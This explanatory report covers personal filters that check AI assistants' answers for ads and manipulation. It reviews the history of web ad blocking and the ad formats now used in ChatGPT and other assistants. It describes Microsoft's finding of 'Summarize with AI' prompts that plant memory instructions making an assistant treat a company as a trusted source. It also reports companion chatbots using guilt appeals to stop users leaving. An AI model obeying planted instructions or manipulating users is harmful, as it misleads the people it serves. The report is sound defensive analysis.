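# Small local models as filters for ads and manipulation in AI assistants' answers

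## What would a personal filter for AI answers do?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot answers questions using a large language model, a program trained to produce text. The model usually runs on the servers of the company that offers the assistant (the provider). The user sees a finished answer and often cannot tell whether the provider, or a business that paid the provider, shaped the wording. One proposed remedy is a personal filter, which is software the user controls that checks each answer before the user sees it and flags, cuts or rewrites whatever looks like advertising or manipulation.

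A small local model would read the assistant's answers. This is a language model or text classifier compact enough to run on the user's own phone or computer. Conversations with an assistant can be private, and a filter on someone else's server would expose them to another company. A local model also spares the user a fee for every check. The drawback is limited computing power. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) expect people to run ad blockers of this kind on ordinary devices that have little of it.

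Many web users already have a similar tool, the browser ad blocker. It uses filter lists, which are maintained sets of rules for which requests or page elements to block. Those lists still catch a good deal of chatbot advertising. According to Cornelius (2026), in *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million*, a post on the Adblock Plus blog, ads in assistants mostly appear as separate, labelled units, typically at the end of an answer. But filter lists can't catch what researchers call a generated native ad, a promotion that a language model writes into an answer so that it reads like the rest of the text. Heineking and colleagues point out that a blocker can detect such an ad only from its wording.

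### From the question to the screen

When the user types a question into the assistant's website or app, the provider's model writes an answer on its server and sends it back. The filter, which might be a browser extension, holds the answer before it reaches the screen and passes it to the small local model. It may pass along the question too, since a brand name that looks out of place in a history lesson is what someone shopping for shoes wants to see. The filter's detector decides whether the text contains an ad or manipulation. Some detectors judge a whole answer or sentence, while others mark the exact words. The filter acts on the result before the user sees anything.

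A personal filter can flag, cut or rewrite a suspect passage. Flagging adds a highlight or a note without changing the text, so a mistake does little harm, but the user still reads the ad. Cutting deletes the passage. This is simple and fast if the ad fills its own sentence, but if the ad shares a sentence with something useful, the useful part is lost too. Rewriting uses a model to write a version without the promotion, which can save the useful part but may add something that was not in the original.

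*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a different arrangement on people. A second model, the warden, follows the whole conversation and after each turn either sends the user a private warning or stays silent. It cannot block or change a message. This is close to flagging, but unlike a flag, which is attached to particular words, a warden's warning can be about where the conversation is heading.

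### A recipe for pizza dough

A blog post that predicted an "LLM ad blocker" illustrates the idea with a recipe. Someone asks an assistant how to make pizza dough at home. The assistant recommends high-protein flour, then says to use "FreshFlour Brand Premium Tipo 00" (an invented brand) for the best results because it has the ideal protein content. It also mentions 20% off through a partner link. The recipe that follows calls for 500 grams of "this flour".

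Before any of this reaches the user, the filter sends it to another model with a clean-up prompt to remove all commercial interest, replace brand names with generic terms, delete every suggestion to buy something and leave a purely informational text. The cleaned answer again recommends high-protein flour, "specifically Tipo 00 flour", which it describes as having the ideal protein content for pizza dough, and then immediately lists the 500 grams.

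The rewrite kept the type of flour, the reason for choosing it and the quantity, but dropped the brand, the word "premium", the promise of best results, the discount and the link. The edit is neat and removes nothing a cook would need.

In the original, the protein claim was a seller's claim about one product, but the cleaned answer presents it in a neutral tone as a fact about all Tipo 00 flour. The second model had no evidence for that. (Tipo 00 is an Italian grade for how refined a flour is, and protein content varies among flours with that label.) The filter removed the mention of the seller but kept part of the sales pitch, which the reader is now less likely to question. Flagging the original sentence would have avoided this.

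The post is a proposal. It estimates that the second pass would add two or three seconds to each answer and says the result would be guaranteed free of advertising, but it reports no tests or measurements to support either claim. It does say that the clean-up prompts would need constant updating, much as filter lists do, as advertisers adapt.

### Earlier and more ambitious versions

In its 2023 article *Fighting fire with fire*, AdGuard, which sells ad blockers, compared several ways to keep ads out of AI assistants' answers. The user could begin the conversation by telling the model not to show ads. This is easy, but the model can only take a limited amount of text into account, so the user has to repeat the instruction from time to time. The user's software could instead add the instruction to each question. This is also easy, but the provider can build guards against it, and it doesn't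 stop ads that ordinary software appends after the model has finished.

AdGuard preferred to pass the finished answer through a "clean" language model, because this works no matter how the ad got into the text. The drawback is that every question requires a second model request. The user's software would have reached the clean model over the internet, with an access key from a company such as OpenAI, rather than running it locally. At the end, the article mentioned a possible custom model built to detect and remove ads, which AdGuard expected to be more efficient but called hypothetical.

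*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch, et al., 2024) aims to lay the foundation for "a novel generation of ad blockers". It notes that tools that highlight ads and tools that rewrite answers both need a detector first. A forum post about highly persuasive AI systems similarly suggests having a weaker model rephrase what a stronger one writes before people read it.

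By February 2026, Fastino, a company that makes small language models, had released *LLM Ad Blocker*, a Chrome extension similar to AdGuard's hypothetical tool. It loads a model called GLiNER into the browser. GLiNER picks out names and other chosen kinds of phrase in a text, and Fastino adapted it to find the ads in chatbot answers that the extension hides. The company says that the analysis happens on the device and that it stores no conversations. The extension shows that such a filter can be built and released, but its listing, which showed 46 users, gave no figures for how accurately it works. Another extension, *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)*, applies rules about meaning to web pages in general and can run on Gemini Nano, a small Google model that comes with Chrome.

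The essayist Gwern proposes the most ambitious version in *Guardian Angels* (2025, last revised in June 2026). Gwern recalls a great-aunt who received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself on the telephone and had her daughter screen everything. Gwern doesn't expect to do much better in a few years, once AI systems write the scams, and wants a model to do the screening that the daughter did.

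The guardian angel would emulate its user. It would learn one person's personality, values and preferences from emails, chat logs and past sessions, ask that person questions when unsure, and keep training on the answers. Gwern argues for this design on security grounds. A general-purpose assistant serves anyone, so a stranger can redirect it by putting an instruction in text it reads. Gwern speculates that a model trained to have one person's aims would read such an instruction without obeying it, as a sensible person does with a phishing email. Besides screening messages, the guardian angel would write and plan for its user and supervise other AI agents.

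Gwern opposes running the guardian angel at home. Gwern calls local models a particularly dangerous temptation because people do not want to maintain servers, relatives and thieves can get at a machine in a house, and home power and internet connections are limited. Gwern expects tamper-proof cloud servers with encrypted connections instead, and advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month. Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the job, since a model that retrains continually on someone's whole life needs far more machinery than a classifier that marks ads in a paragraph. The security worry also applies to the small filter, because a filter that reads an answer also reads any instruction that somebody has hidden in it. So far the guardian angel is only an idea. Gwern describes a first prototype, to be trained on Gwern's own writing, but reports no results.

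Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, uses the same name for a narrower system that would warn users when they may be about to do something they could seriously regret. It would monitor the user's decisions, whereas a filter checks incoming text.

### Advertising is one target and manipulation another

A filter has to look for different things to detect ads and manipulation, though proposals tend to mention them together. Persuasion is the broadest term, covering any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage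 the quality of a person's decisions. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately plants a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) keeps this scheme and distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

Advertising is defined by its purpose, which is to promote a product, service or brand for the seller's benefit, and its methods can be good or bad. Heineking and colleagues classify generated native ads by whether they are overt or covert and whether their appeal is rational or emotional. An overt ad seeks attention through glowing language or a large share of the answer, while a covert ad may mention the product as just one option among several. A rational appeal lists features such as price or battery life, and an emotional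 appeal plays on joy, nostalgia or fear.

Suppose someone asks for a light laptop for long train journeys. The answer recommends a model under the label "sponsored" and states its weight, price and battery life correctly. The recommendation is promotional but not misleading, and some users would want to keep it.

Suppose someone says goodbye to a companion app, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, and it replies, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." A detector trained on ads would miss this reply because it promotes no product. The example comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examined replies to 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found guilt appeals, teasing hooks and similar tactics in 37% of the replies.

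The two are often mixed. The blog post with the pizza recipe also imagines an assistant that knows its user is stressed and trying to write a novel, and tells them that many authors keep up their energy with a certain brand of supplement. One of the post's clean-up prompts would replace the brand name with "cognitive supplements", which removes the ad but leaves an unsupported health claim aimed at a stressed person. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about people, noting that a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is therefore clear enough in theory but hard to maintain in practice.

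Hidden ads are even harder to classify when their content is true. An unlabeled paid recommendation whose facts are all correct provides relevant facts, as El-Sayed and colleagues require of rational persuasion. But Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and a hidden ad conceals its goal. Whoever builds a filter has to decide whether such an ad counts as rational persuasion. That decision is hard to apply in practice because a paid recommendation and an honest one can have the same wording.

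Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgement whether or not it succeeds, from the harm in its outcome, such as a bad purchase. A filter has access only to the text of an answer, not its consequences, so it can only assess the process.

### Who does the influencing

The provider may have its own reasons to steer the user, even without an outside advertiser. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues see this as a motive for the apps' attempts to keep users talking when they say goodbye.

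An advertiser may instead pay the provider. Researchers have proposed auctions in which businesses bid for a place in the answer, which keeps the ad in a distinct passage that a filter could cut. Heineking and colleagues also describe designs in which the bids change how likely the model is to pick each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The entire answer could then lean towards the advertisers' interests, with no separate ad for a filter to cut.

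A third party can also influence an assistant's answers without paying anyone, by planting text where the assistant will read it. Microsoft's security researchers found websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a ready-made request (Microsoft, 2026). The request asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction in its memory, it treats it as the user's own preference in later conversations. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses. These figures count attempts, and how well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time.

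A filter that reads the finished answer doesn't need to know where a promotional sentence came from, which was AdGuard's argument for filtering the output. The origin does affect who else might help. Providers have strong reasons to keep outsiders from tampering with their assistants, and Microsoft has added protections to its own. Providers have much less reason to remove ads they sell, so a filter under the user's control is most useful where the provider itself profits from the influence.

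### How to count a detector's mistakes

A detector can fail by missing a real ad or by raising an alarm about honest text, which is called a false positive. Recall is the share of real ads that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. The same measures apply to detecting manipulative messages.

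The table uses invented numbers. One detector checks 1,000 answers in a setting where ads are common and 1,000 in a setting where they are rare. In both settings, it finds 90% of the ads and wrongly flags about 2% of the answers without ads.

| | Ads common | Ads rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an ad | 100 | 10 |
| Honest answers | 900 | 990 |
| Ads found | 90 | 9 |
| Ads missed | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 18 | 20 |
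| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |
| F1 score | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but where ads are rare, more than two thirds of its alarms are wrong because there is much more ad-free text for it to flag by mistake. The precision that researchers report therefore depends on how common ads are in their test set. In the main test set of Heineking and colleagues, 1,904 of 6,220 answers, nearly a third, contained an ad. A user whose assistant advertises less often than that should expect lower precision from the same detector.

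The harm from a false positive depends on whether the filter flags suspect sentences or deletes them. A needless flag is a brief distraction, but a needless deletion removes an honest sentence, perhaps the one that named the right medicine, and the user may never know it was there. A filter that deletes therefore needs higher precision than one that flags, and its maker may have to accept lower recall to get it.

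People also disagree about which alarms are false. Some of the supposed false positives that Schmidt and colleagues examined were answers in which a search assistant had picked up the promotional tone of a company's own website, though nobody had inserted an ad. The researchers scored these alarms as errors but considered them correct for ad blocking.

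## How did the contest between ad blockers and advertisers go on the web?

The browser ad blocker is the closest precedent for a personal filter on AI answers. It runs on the user's device and removes material that someone paid to show them, so someone loses money whenever it works. Websites and advertisers have had about twenty years to respond.

Many of the ads on a web page come from another company's server, and the browser sends a separate request for each one. An ad blocker can stop that request, so the ad never arrives, or it can let everything load and then hide the part of the page that contains the ad. Both methods follow a filter list. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from EasyList, the most prominent filter list. The rule `.com/doubleclick/` stops any request whose address contains those characters. (DoubleClick is a Google advertising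 service.) The rule `###Ad3Right` hides any box on a page that the site's programmers named "Ad3Right".

Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018, later revised), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted the rules of each type in EasyList in February 2019.

| Type of rule | What it does | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Stops a request to a matching address | 33,703 | 47.3% |
| Exception | Lets through a request that a network rule would stop | 6,125 | 8.6% |
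| Element | Hides a matching part of the page | 31,389 | 44.1% |

Stopping the request for an ad saves data and keeps the advertiser's server from learning about the visit. Hiding the ad usually does neither, because the browser still downloads it, but hiding works where a blocker can't stop the request.

Readers recognise an ad by how it looks and what it says, but these filter-list rules all identify it by addresses and names in the page's code, which readers don't see. A site can therefore escape a rule by changing its code without changing how the ad looks.

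### Volunteers and their lists

Rick Petnel started EasyList in 2005, and a small group of volunteers maintains it. Anyone can read the list, copy it or propose a change. Snyder and colleagues studied nine years of its edit history and found that contributors had added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. The project's forum had more than 6,000 members, but five people made 77% of the changes. The median time between changes was just over an hour.

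The researchers visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018 to find out how many of EasyList's rules were used. Half were the most popular sites on the web, and the other half were chosen at random from less popular ones. The researchers recorded every request the browser made and checked it against that day's EasyList. About 90% of the network and exception rules never matched a request during the study, and only 5% matched one on an average day.

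The rules that matched most often were old and general. One from 2010, which applies to addresses containing ".com/ads/", matched 748,330 times. Contributors added 2,202 rules during the study, and fewer than a tenth of those matched even once. The new rules that did match averaged 0.65 matches a day, compared with 6.14 for older ones.

Some unused rules may still be useful. The researchers browsed from a data center in the United States without logging in to anything, so a rule for a small foreign website had little chance to match. Still, long lists take time to load. An iPhone X took 7.4 seconds to prepare 40,000 rules for use, and an older iPhone 6s took 11.6. Volunteers also rarely remove old rules. Half of the rules they did remove had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

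### Ads that move to another address

The simplest way around a network rule is to serve the same file from another address. Snyder and colleagues tracked this by comparing the contents of files. They counted it as evasion if a new rule blocked a file and an identical file then appeared at an address the rule didn't cover.

In 1,612 cases a file moved to a different domain, such as from betrad.com to evidon.com. In 176 cases the advertiser removed the ad's dimensions from the address, since EasyList has rules for common banner sizes such as 160 by 600 pixels. In 73 cases the word "ad" or "ads" disappeared from the address. One site renamed a folder from "ad" to "gen".

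In another 84 cases, the file moved to the website's own address. CNN's site, for example, had loaded files from turner.com, and after a rule blocked them, it served the same files from cdn.cnn.com. This is harder to block because a rule broad enough to stop everything from that address would also stop the pictures and scripts that the page needs.

Most advertisers did not evade new blocking rules, at least during the study. Widespread evasion would have made the number of blocked files drop back some time after each new rule, but the researchers saw no such pattern.

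### Sites that look for blockers

A website can also leave its ads unchanged and check whether the visitor is blocking them. It can test whether a well-known advertising script has loaded, check whether a fake ad placed as bait has been removed, or measure the small delays that a blocker causes. If it detects a blocker, it can refuse to show the article or ask the visitor to switch the blocker off. Some sites ask for a subscription instead, according to Gupta and Panda's review *Block the blocker* (2020).

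*Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues, 2016) found scripts that detect ad blockers on at least 6.7% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The scripts came from 12 suppliers, some of which had a direct interest in online advertising.

Other counts from those years differ widely. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) cites a scan of the top 100,000 sites for pages that detected a blocker and asked the visitor to turn it off, which found 0.7%, and a comparison of how the code on the top 5,000 sites ran with and without a blocker, which found 30.5%. The second figure is higher than the 6.7% from Nithyanand's team mostly because that team looked only for services that several websites shared, and so missed scripts that a site had written for itself. In *Ad-blocking*, Garimella and colleagues (2017) found detection scripts on 10.8% of the news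 pages they visited without a blocker, and on 33% with AdBlock or Adblock Plus switched on.

Sites that restrict access for people with ad blockers can lose readers. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares ad blockers with other software that acts for users, describes field experiments at Forbes. When Forbes refused to show articles to people with blockers, readers engaged less, and less loyal readers were deterred the most. Offering people with blockers less intrusive ads kept a broader audience and gradually persuaded some readers to let ads through.

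### Blockers that hide

Filter list maintainers responded with rules against the detection scripts. For a sturdier defense, Storey and colleagues built a blocker that websites can't detect.

Their extension lets every ad load and then covers it with a blank box. A script could still find the box by inspecting the page, so the extension also replaces 40 of the functions that scripts use for inspection with versions that report the page as it was before the box appeared. The researchers took the idea from rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system by the same method. They tried the extension on 50 websites known to check for blockers. It hid the ads on all 50, and none of the sites detected it.

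With this kind of hiding, the browser still downloads every ad, so the user saves no data and gets no protection from tracking. A website that checks carefully can also detect that some extension has altered the page's functions, though not that the extension is an ad blocker.

The researchers also tried to find the detection code on each site and disable it. This also worked on all 50 sites, but the sites used 40 different detection methods, and someone had to write a countermeasure for each. They concluded that hiding gave users the better chance.

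### Ads that look like everything else in the code

Facebook sells and delivers its own advertising, so blockers had to rely on hiding the ads in its news feed. On August 9, 2016, Facebook changed its pages to make that impossible. Storey and colleagues explain that an EasyList rule could check the name of a box and the names of the boxes around it, but not its contents. Facebook gave ads and friends' posts identical outer boxes and left the differences inside.

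Within days EasyList's volunteers found a difference that Facebook had overlooked, and Facebook removed it. When the researchers wrote their paper the following year, Adblock Plus still couldn't block ads in the news feed. The change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year, while people were using Facebook less on desktops.

According to *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), Facebook also put hidden advertising labels inside ordinary posts, so that a blocker that searched for the label would hide posts from the user's friends. Users who keep missing friends' posts because of these false positives have a good reason to uninstall the blocker.

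### Ads inside the video

For years YouTube sent its ads separately from its videos. A script in the browser paused the video at certain points to play ads, and a blocker only had to stop the script, as heise online's *YouTube tests new technology against ad blockers* explains. In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock reported that YouTube was testing a different method with a small number of users, in which its servers joined the ads to the video and sent both as one stream.

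AdGuard's *New YouTube ad strategy* describes the ad in such a stream as indistinguishable from the content. AdGuard makes ad blockers and is describing its own difficulty, but SponsorBlock had trouble too. SponsorBlock skips promotional passages in videos using start and end times that its users submit, and an ad of unknown length at the beginning shifts all the later times. When Gizmodo (2024) asked about the test, Google replied that it was improving how it delivered ads and videos, that people with ad blockers might have a worse experience, and that ad blockers broke YouTube's terms of service.

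This move is the closest on the web to a generated native ad, which also reaches the user as part of the content. It has not ended ad blocking on YouTube. In July 2026 DuckDuckGo, best known for its search engine, added a feature to its browser that blocks most YouTube video ads. Mangalam (2026), in *DuckDuckGo's browser now blocks the YouTube ads everyone hates*, warns of longer buffering and occasional hiccups. The feature is on by default and uses filter lists from the ad blocker uBlock Origin, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026). If filter lists still catch most of the ads, YouTube probably still delivers most of them in a form that a blocker can tell apart from the video.

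### Chrome changes what extensions can do

Most ad blockers are browser extensions, so they can do only what the browser allows. Every extension has a manifest, a file that sets out what the extension may do. In November 2018 Google announced Manifest V3, a new version of the format for its Chrome browser.

Under the old version, an ad blocker could look at each request as the browser made it and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives the browser a set of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, gives the limits as 30,000 rules for one extension and 330,000 for all the extensions in a browser. EasyList alone had nearly 40,000 network and exception rules in 2019, but the 4,038 rules that Snyder's team saw in use would fit well within either limit.

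Google cited security and speed as its reasons. Malicious extensions had used the old powers to steal data and insert their own ads. Makers of ad blockers replied that their extensions did not slow the browser, and many users suspected that Google wanted to protect its advertising revenue. Gamba and colleagues call the change a political choice. Google's redesign of the software determined what users can block without banning any ad blocker, and the company had a financial interest in the result.

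According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the Chrome store stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, Chrome disabled the existing ones for all users in July 2025, and the store removed the last of them on August 31, 2026. Between those last two dates, Chrome's developers began closing the remaining workarounds, as reported in June 2026 in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker* (Gangwar, 2026).

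The best-known ad blocker affected was uBlock Origin, which had more than 34 million users on Chrome in August 2024. Its users can switch to uBlock Origin Lite, a version that works within the new limits, or to another browser. Firefox still offers the full version, and Brave, a browser with ad blocking built in, now hosts it on its own servers (Keverenge, 2026, *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*). Microsoft is following Google in moving users of its Edge browser to Manifest V3. It began in August and aims to finish with consumers by the end of 2026 and with businesses in early 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

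The Frankfurt researchers tested whether the new rules made blockers worse. They ran old and new versions of four popular ad blockers side by side on 114 websites funded by advertising, and repeated the test ten times. On average, the old and new versions differed by 0.04 blocked ads per website, far too little to distinguish from chance. Tracker blocking did not get worse either, and one blocker's new version did better than its old one. However, the new versions left more empty frames where ads had been.

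That is good evidence for ordinary browsing, but it leaves out the hardest cases. The main sample excluded websites that used measures against ad blocking, where a blocker most needs to adapt. The test also couldn't measure how quickly a blocker responds when a site changes its ads, which is when a list fixed in advance should be at the greatest disadvantage.

### Should users win in the end?

Storey and colleagues argued that ad blockers have the advantage over publishers, although many people expected the contest to escalate forever or end in the publishers' favor. They divided it into three smaller contests: sites disguise ads while blockers try to recognise them, sites try to detect blockers while blockers hide, and sites run detection scripts while blockers try to disable them. In their analysis, the escalation stops there because a browser extension has more power than a script on a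 page and can rewrite the script, which can't alter the extension.

The researchers' argument that users have the advantage rested on two premises. One was that the law keeps ads recognisable to people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a paid ad that consumers can't recognise as deceptive, and European directives contain similar requirements. The advertising industry also has its own standard label, the AdChoices icon. A blocker could therefore ignore the code and look for what a person would see, such as the icon or the word "Sponsored". A site can escape a filter list by changing an address, but to escape a blocker that reads labels, it would have to make the label harder to recognise, which would risk breaking the law.

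Researchers built a blocker that recognised ads by their disclosure labels, though the version they released to the public only highlighted ads. It recognised all 50 Facebook ads they tried. On news sites it found 208 of 212 ads with the AdChoices icon and raised three false alarms. However, it could miss unlabelled ads, and 37 of the 173 ads that the researchers examined by hand carried no disclosure. They expected that share to fall as the industry matured.

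They also assumed that users control their browsers and can change them at will, including by giving an extension whatever powers it needs. They knew this was not always true, since a browser maker that makes its money from advertising might be unsympathetic, and phones often restrict what users can install. They answered that at least some browser makers would support ad blocking as long as enough people wanted it.

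Tramèr and colleagues showed that a program may fail to recognise an ad even if the law guarantees that a person can. They tested seven visual detectors, some that looked for the AdChoices icon and others that judged the whole ad or a picture of the whole page. By changing images in ways people would hardly notice, they made every detector miss ads or see ads where there were none. The label stays readable to people, so a site could do this and still comply with the law.

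They also argued that the blocker would stay at a disadvantage. It runs on the user's computer, so anyone can download it, study it and take their time preparing an attack, while the blocker has to decide almost instantly on ordinary hardware. If its developers train it to resist one set of altered images, producing a new set takes far less work than the training did. Blocking more wouldn't solve this, because an opponent can exploit false positives too. In one demonstration, a picture that one Facebook user posted made a detector mark another user's harmless post as an ad.

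These experiments are several years old, and the researchers acknowledged that machine learning might one day match human perception. But their argument that advertisers can study the ad blocker doesn't depend on images. The researchers also fooled a program that detects radio ads, and advertisers could inspect a small local model that reads text just as easily.

Manifest V3 tested the other premise. At most, the history supports the weaker claim that some browser makers will support ad blockers, as Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo do. But people who want the full version of uBlock Origin now have to leave Chrome, and many will not bother. Neither premise necessarily holds for an AI assistant, whose provider may control both the app and the answer.

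### Acceptable Ads

In 2011, while the technical contest continued, Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, offered advertisers a compromise called Acceptable Ads. The scheme sets criteria for the size, placement, animation and labelling of ads. Adblock Plus allows ads that meet these criteria by default, and larger advertisers pay a fee to take part. Publishers sued over the blocking and the fees, but German courts upheld both.

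Cornelius Witt, who leads communications for Adblock Plus at Eyeo, defends this kind of compromise in *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson*, an opinion piece that TechRadar published in August 2026. He argues that the ad blocking wars ended in "a treaty, not a victory", under which many users tolerate certain formats, advertisers are open about what they have paid for, users keep a veto, and websites still earn money from ads. Eyeo earns money from the scheme, but the Forbes experiments support his view that many readers will accept milder ads.

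Raymond Hill, who developed uBlock Origin, rejected the scheme. uBlock Origin has no paid exceptions, and its users choose which filter lists to apply and can add their own rules. One reason to object is that a company that charges advertisers for access to its users has a second set of customers to please. Gamba and colleagues make the broader criticism that Acceptable Ads replaced a debate about whether anyone may block advertising, and who should decide, with a narrower one about which formats qualify and at what price.

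Google later took part in a similar arrangement through the Coalition for Better Ads, which it had co-founded with advertising associations and publishers. In 2017 the coalition published a list of unacceptable ad formats. In 2019 Chrome began to filter ads that broke those standards, for all its users. Neither the people who maintain filter lists nor consumer organisations had a formal seat in the coalition. Google, the largest seller of online advertising, thus gained considerable influence over which ads most people's browsers would remove.

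Under a deal like this for AI answers, a filter would let some promotions through because the advertiser had met a standard and paid. Users would then need to know who pays the filter's maker as well as how accurate the filter is.

### Who blocks ads, and who pays for it

*Privacy vs. Profit* cites an estimate that about 31.5% of internet users worldwide use an ad blocker, and Witt's article puts the number at over a billion people. Earlier estimates were lower, but they are hard to compare because some sources counted people and others counted devices, and they covered different countries. For 2015 and 2016 alone, Storey and colleagues list figures from 11% to 26%.

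Websites lose income when visitors block ads. News sites felt this most, because advertising was their main source of income and they were already in financial trouble in the early 2010s. On YouTube, video creators also lose income, because they receive most of the advertising revenue, according to Google.

Users bear some of the cost through subscriptions. YouTube Premium, which removes the ads for a monthly fee, has reached 150 million subscribers, according to TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers*. That figure doesn't show how many pay mainly to avoid ads. People who neither subscribe nor block ads also bear some of the cost, because the ads they see fund pages and videos that people with blockers use for free.

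## What advertising and hidden promotion do AI assistants carry today?

As of December 2026, the ads that large providers openly sell in their assistants are labelled and separate from the assistant's answer. An ordinary ad blocker can hide many of them. Researchers have also designed and tested promotions inside the answer, which only software that reads the text could catch. No large provider has said it sells promotions of this kind.

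### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. Less than two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called them a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI planned to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand next, according to its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which was later updated. Ads reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11.

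At the end of August, OpenAI let businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy ads directly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after the launch. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

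ChatGPT may show ads to people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans will not have ads, and that OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

People on the Free plan can also turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. The help page doesn't say how many messages they give up. If they reach the limit, ChatGPT may offer more use in exchange for turning ads back on. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to* predicted that an ad under an answer would be mildly irritating and that running out of messages halfway through a conversation would be considerably worse. An ad blocker lets users avoid ads without accepting these limits, at OpenAI's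 expense.

The usual ad is a labelled card below the answer. On October 5, OpenAI introduced a visual format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The ad shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image, and disappears when the image is ready. Osmundson's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to test the format in the United States. By October 30, OpenAI had also announced a wider standard ad and opened a beta version of multi-image ads to all advertisers, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026).

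### How OpenAI says it keeps ads out of the answer

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls answer independence. Its help page says that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" a response and that ads run on systems separate from the chat model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how those systems work.

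Suppose someone asks for help planning a potluck dinner. The chat model writes its reply, and separately, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to look for ads that roughly match. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and suggests ads, perhaps one for a meal kit.

The system then checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. It applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforces OpenAI's policies and removes duplicates. An auction, not the language model, determines the placement and price. At the end, the system can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

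Advertisers have little control over which conversations their ads appear in. They bid and supply "context hints", which are plain-language descriptions of the conversations they want to reach. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, report that OpenAI uses a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes and that OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts.

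The chat model can't see the ad either, unless the user shares it and asks about it. If this description is accurate, the ad that wins the auction can't affect the reply above it. But outsiders can't inspect the systems to confirm this, and the promise covers only advertisers, not OpenAI's other commercial partners. OpenAI could also change the policy, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that Altman's change of mind about ads gives people little reason to rely on it.

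### What the other providers do

Qiu and Mei compared the official documents of the main providers in May 2026. The table combines their findings with later reports.

| Assistant | Paid ads | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Labelled card below the answer; images while ChatGPT generates a picture |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google Search) | Yes | Above, below or, in some countries, within an AI Overview; often two side by side in AI Mode |
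| Gemini app (Google) | None as of August 2026 | |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Labelled block below the answer, with a sentence linking it to the conversation |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Chats help Meta choose ads for its other services |
| Grok (xAI) | No official ad product found as of May 2026 | |
| Perplexity | Dropped in February 2026 | Product cards remain, but sellers can't pay for a place |
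| Claude (Anthropic) | No | |

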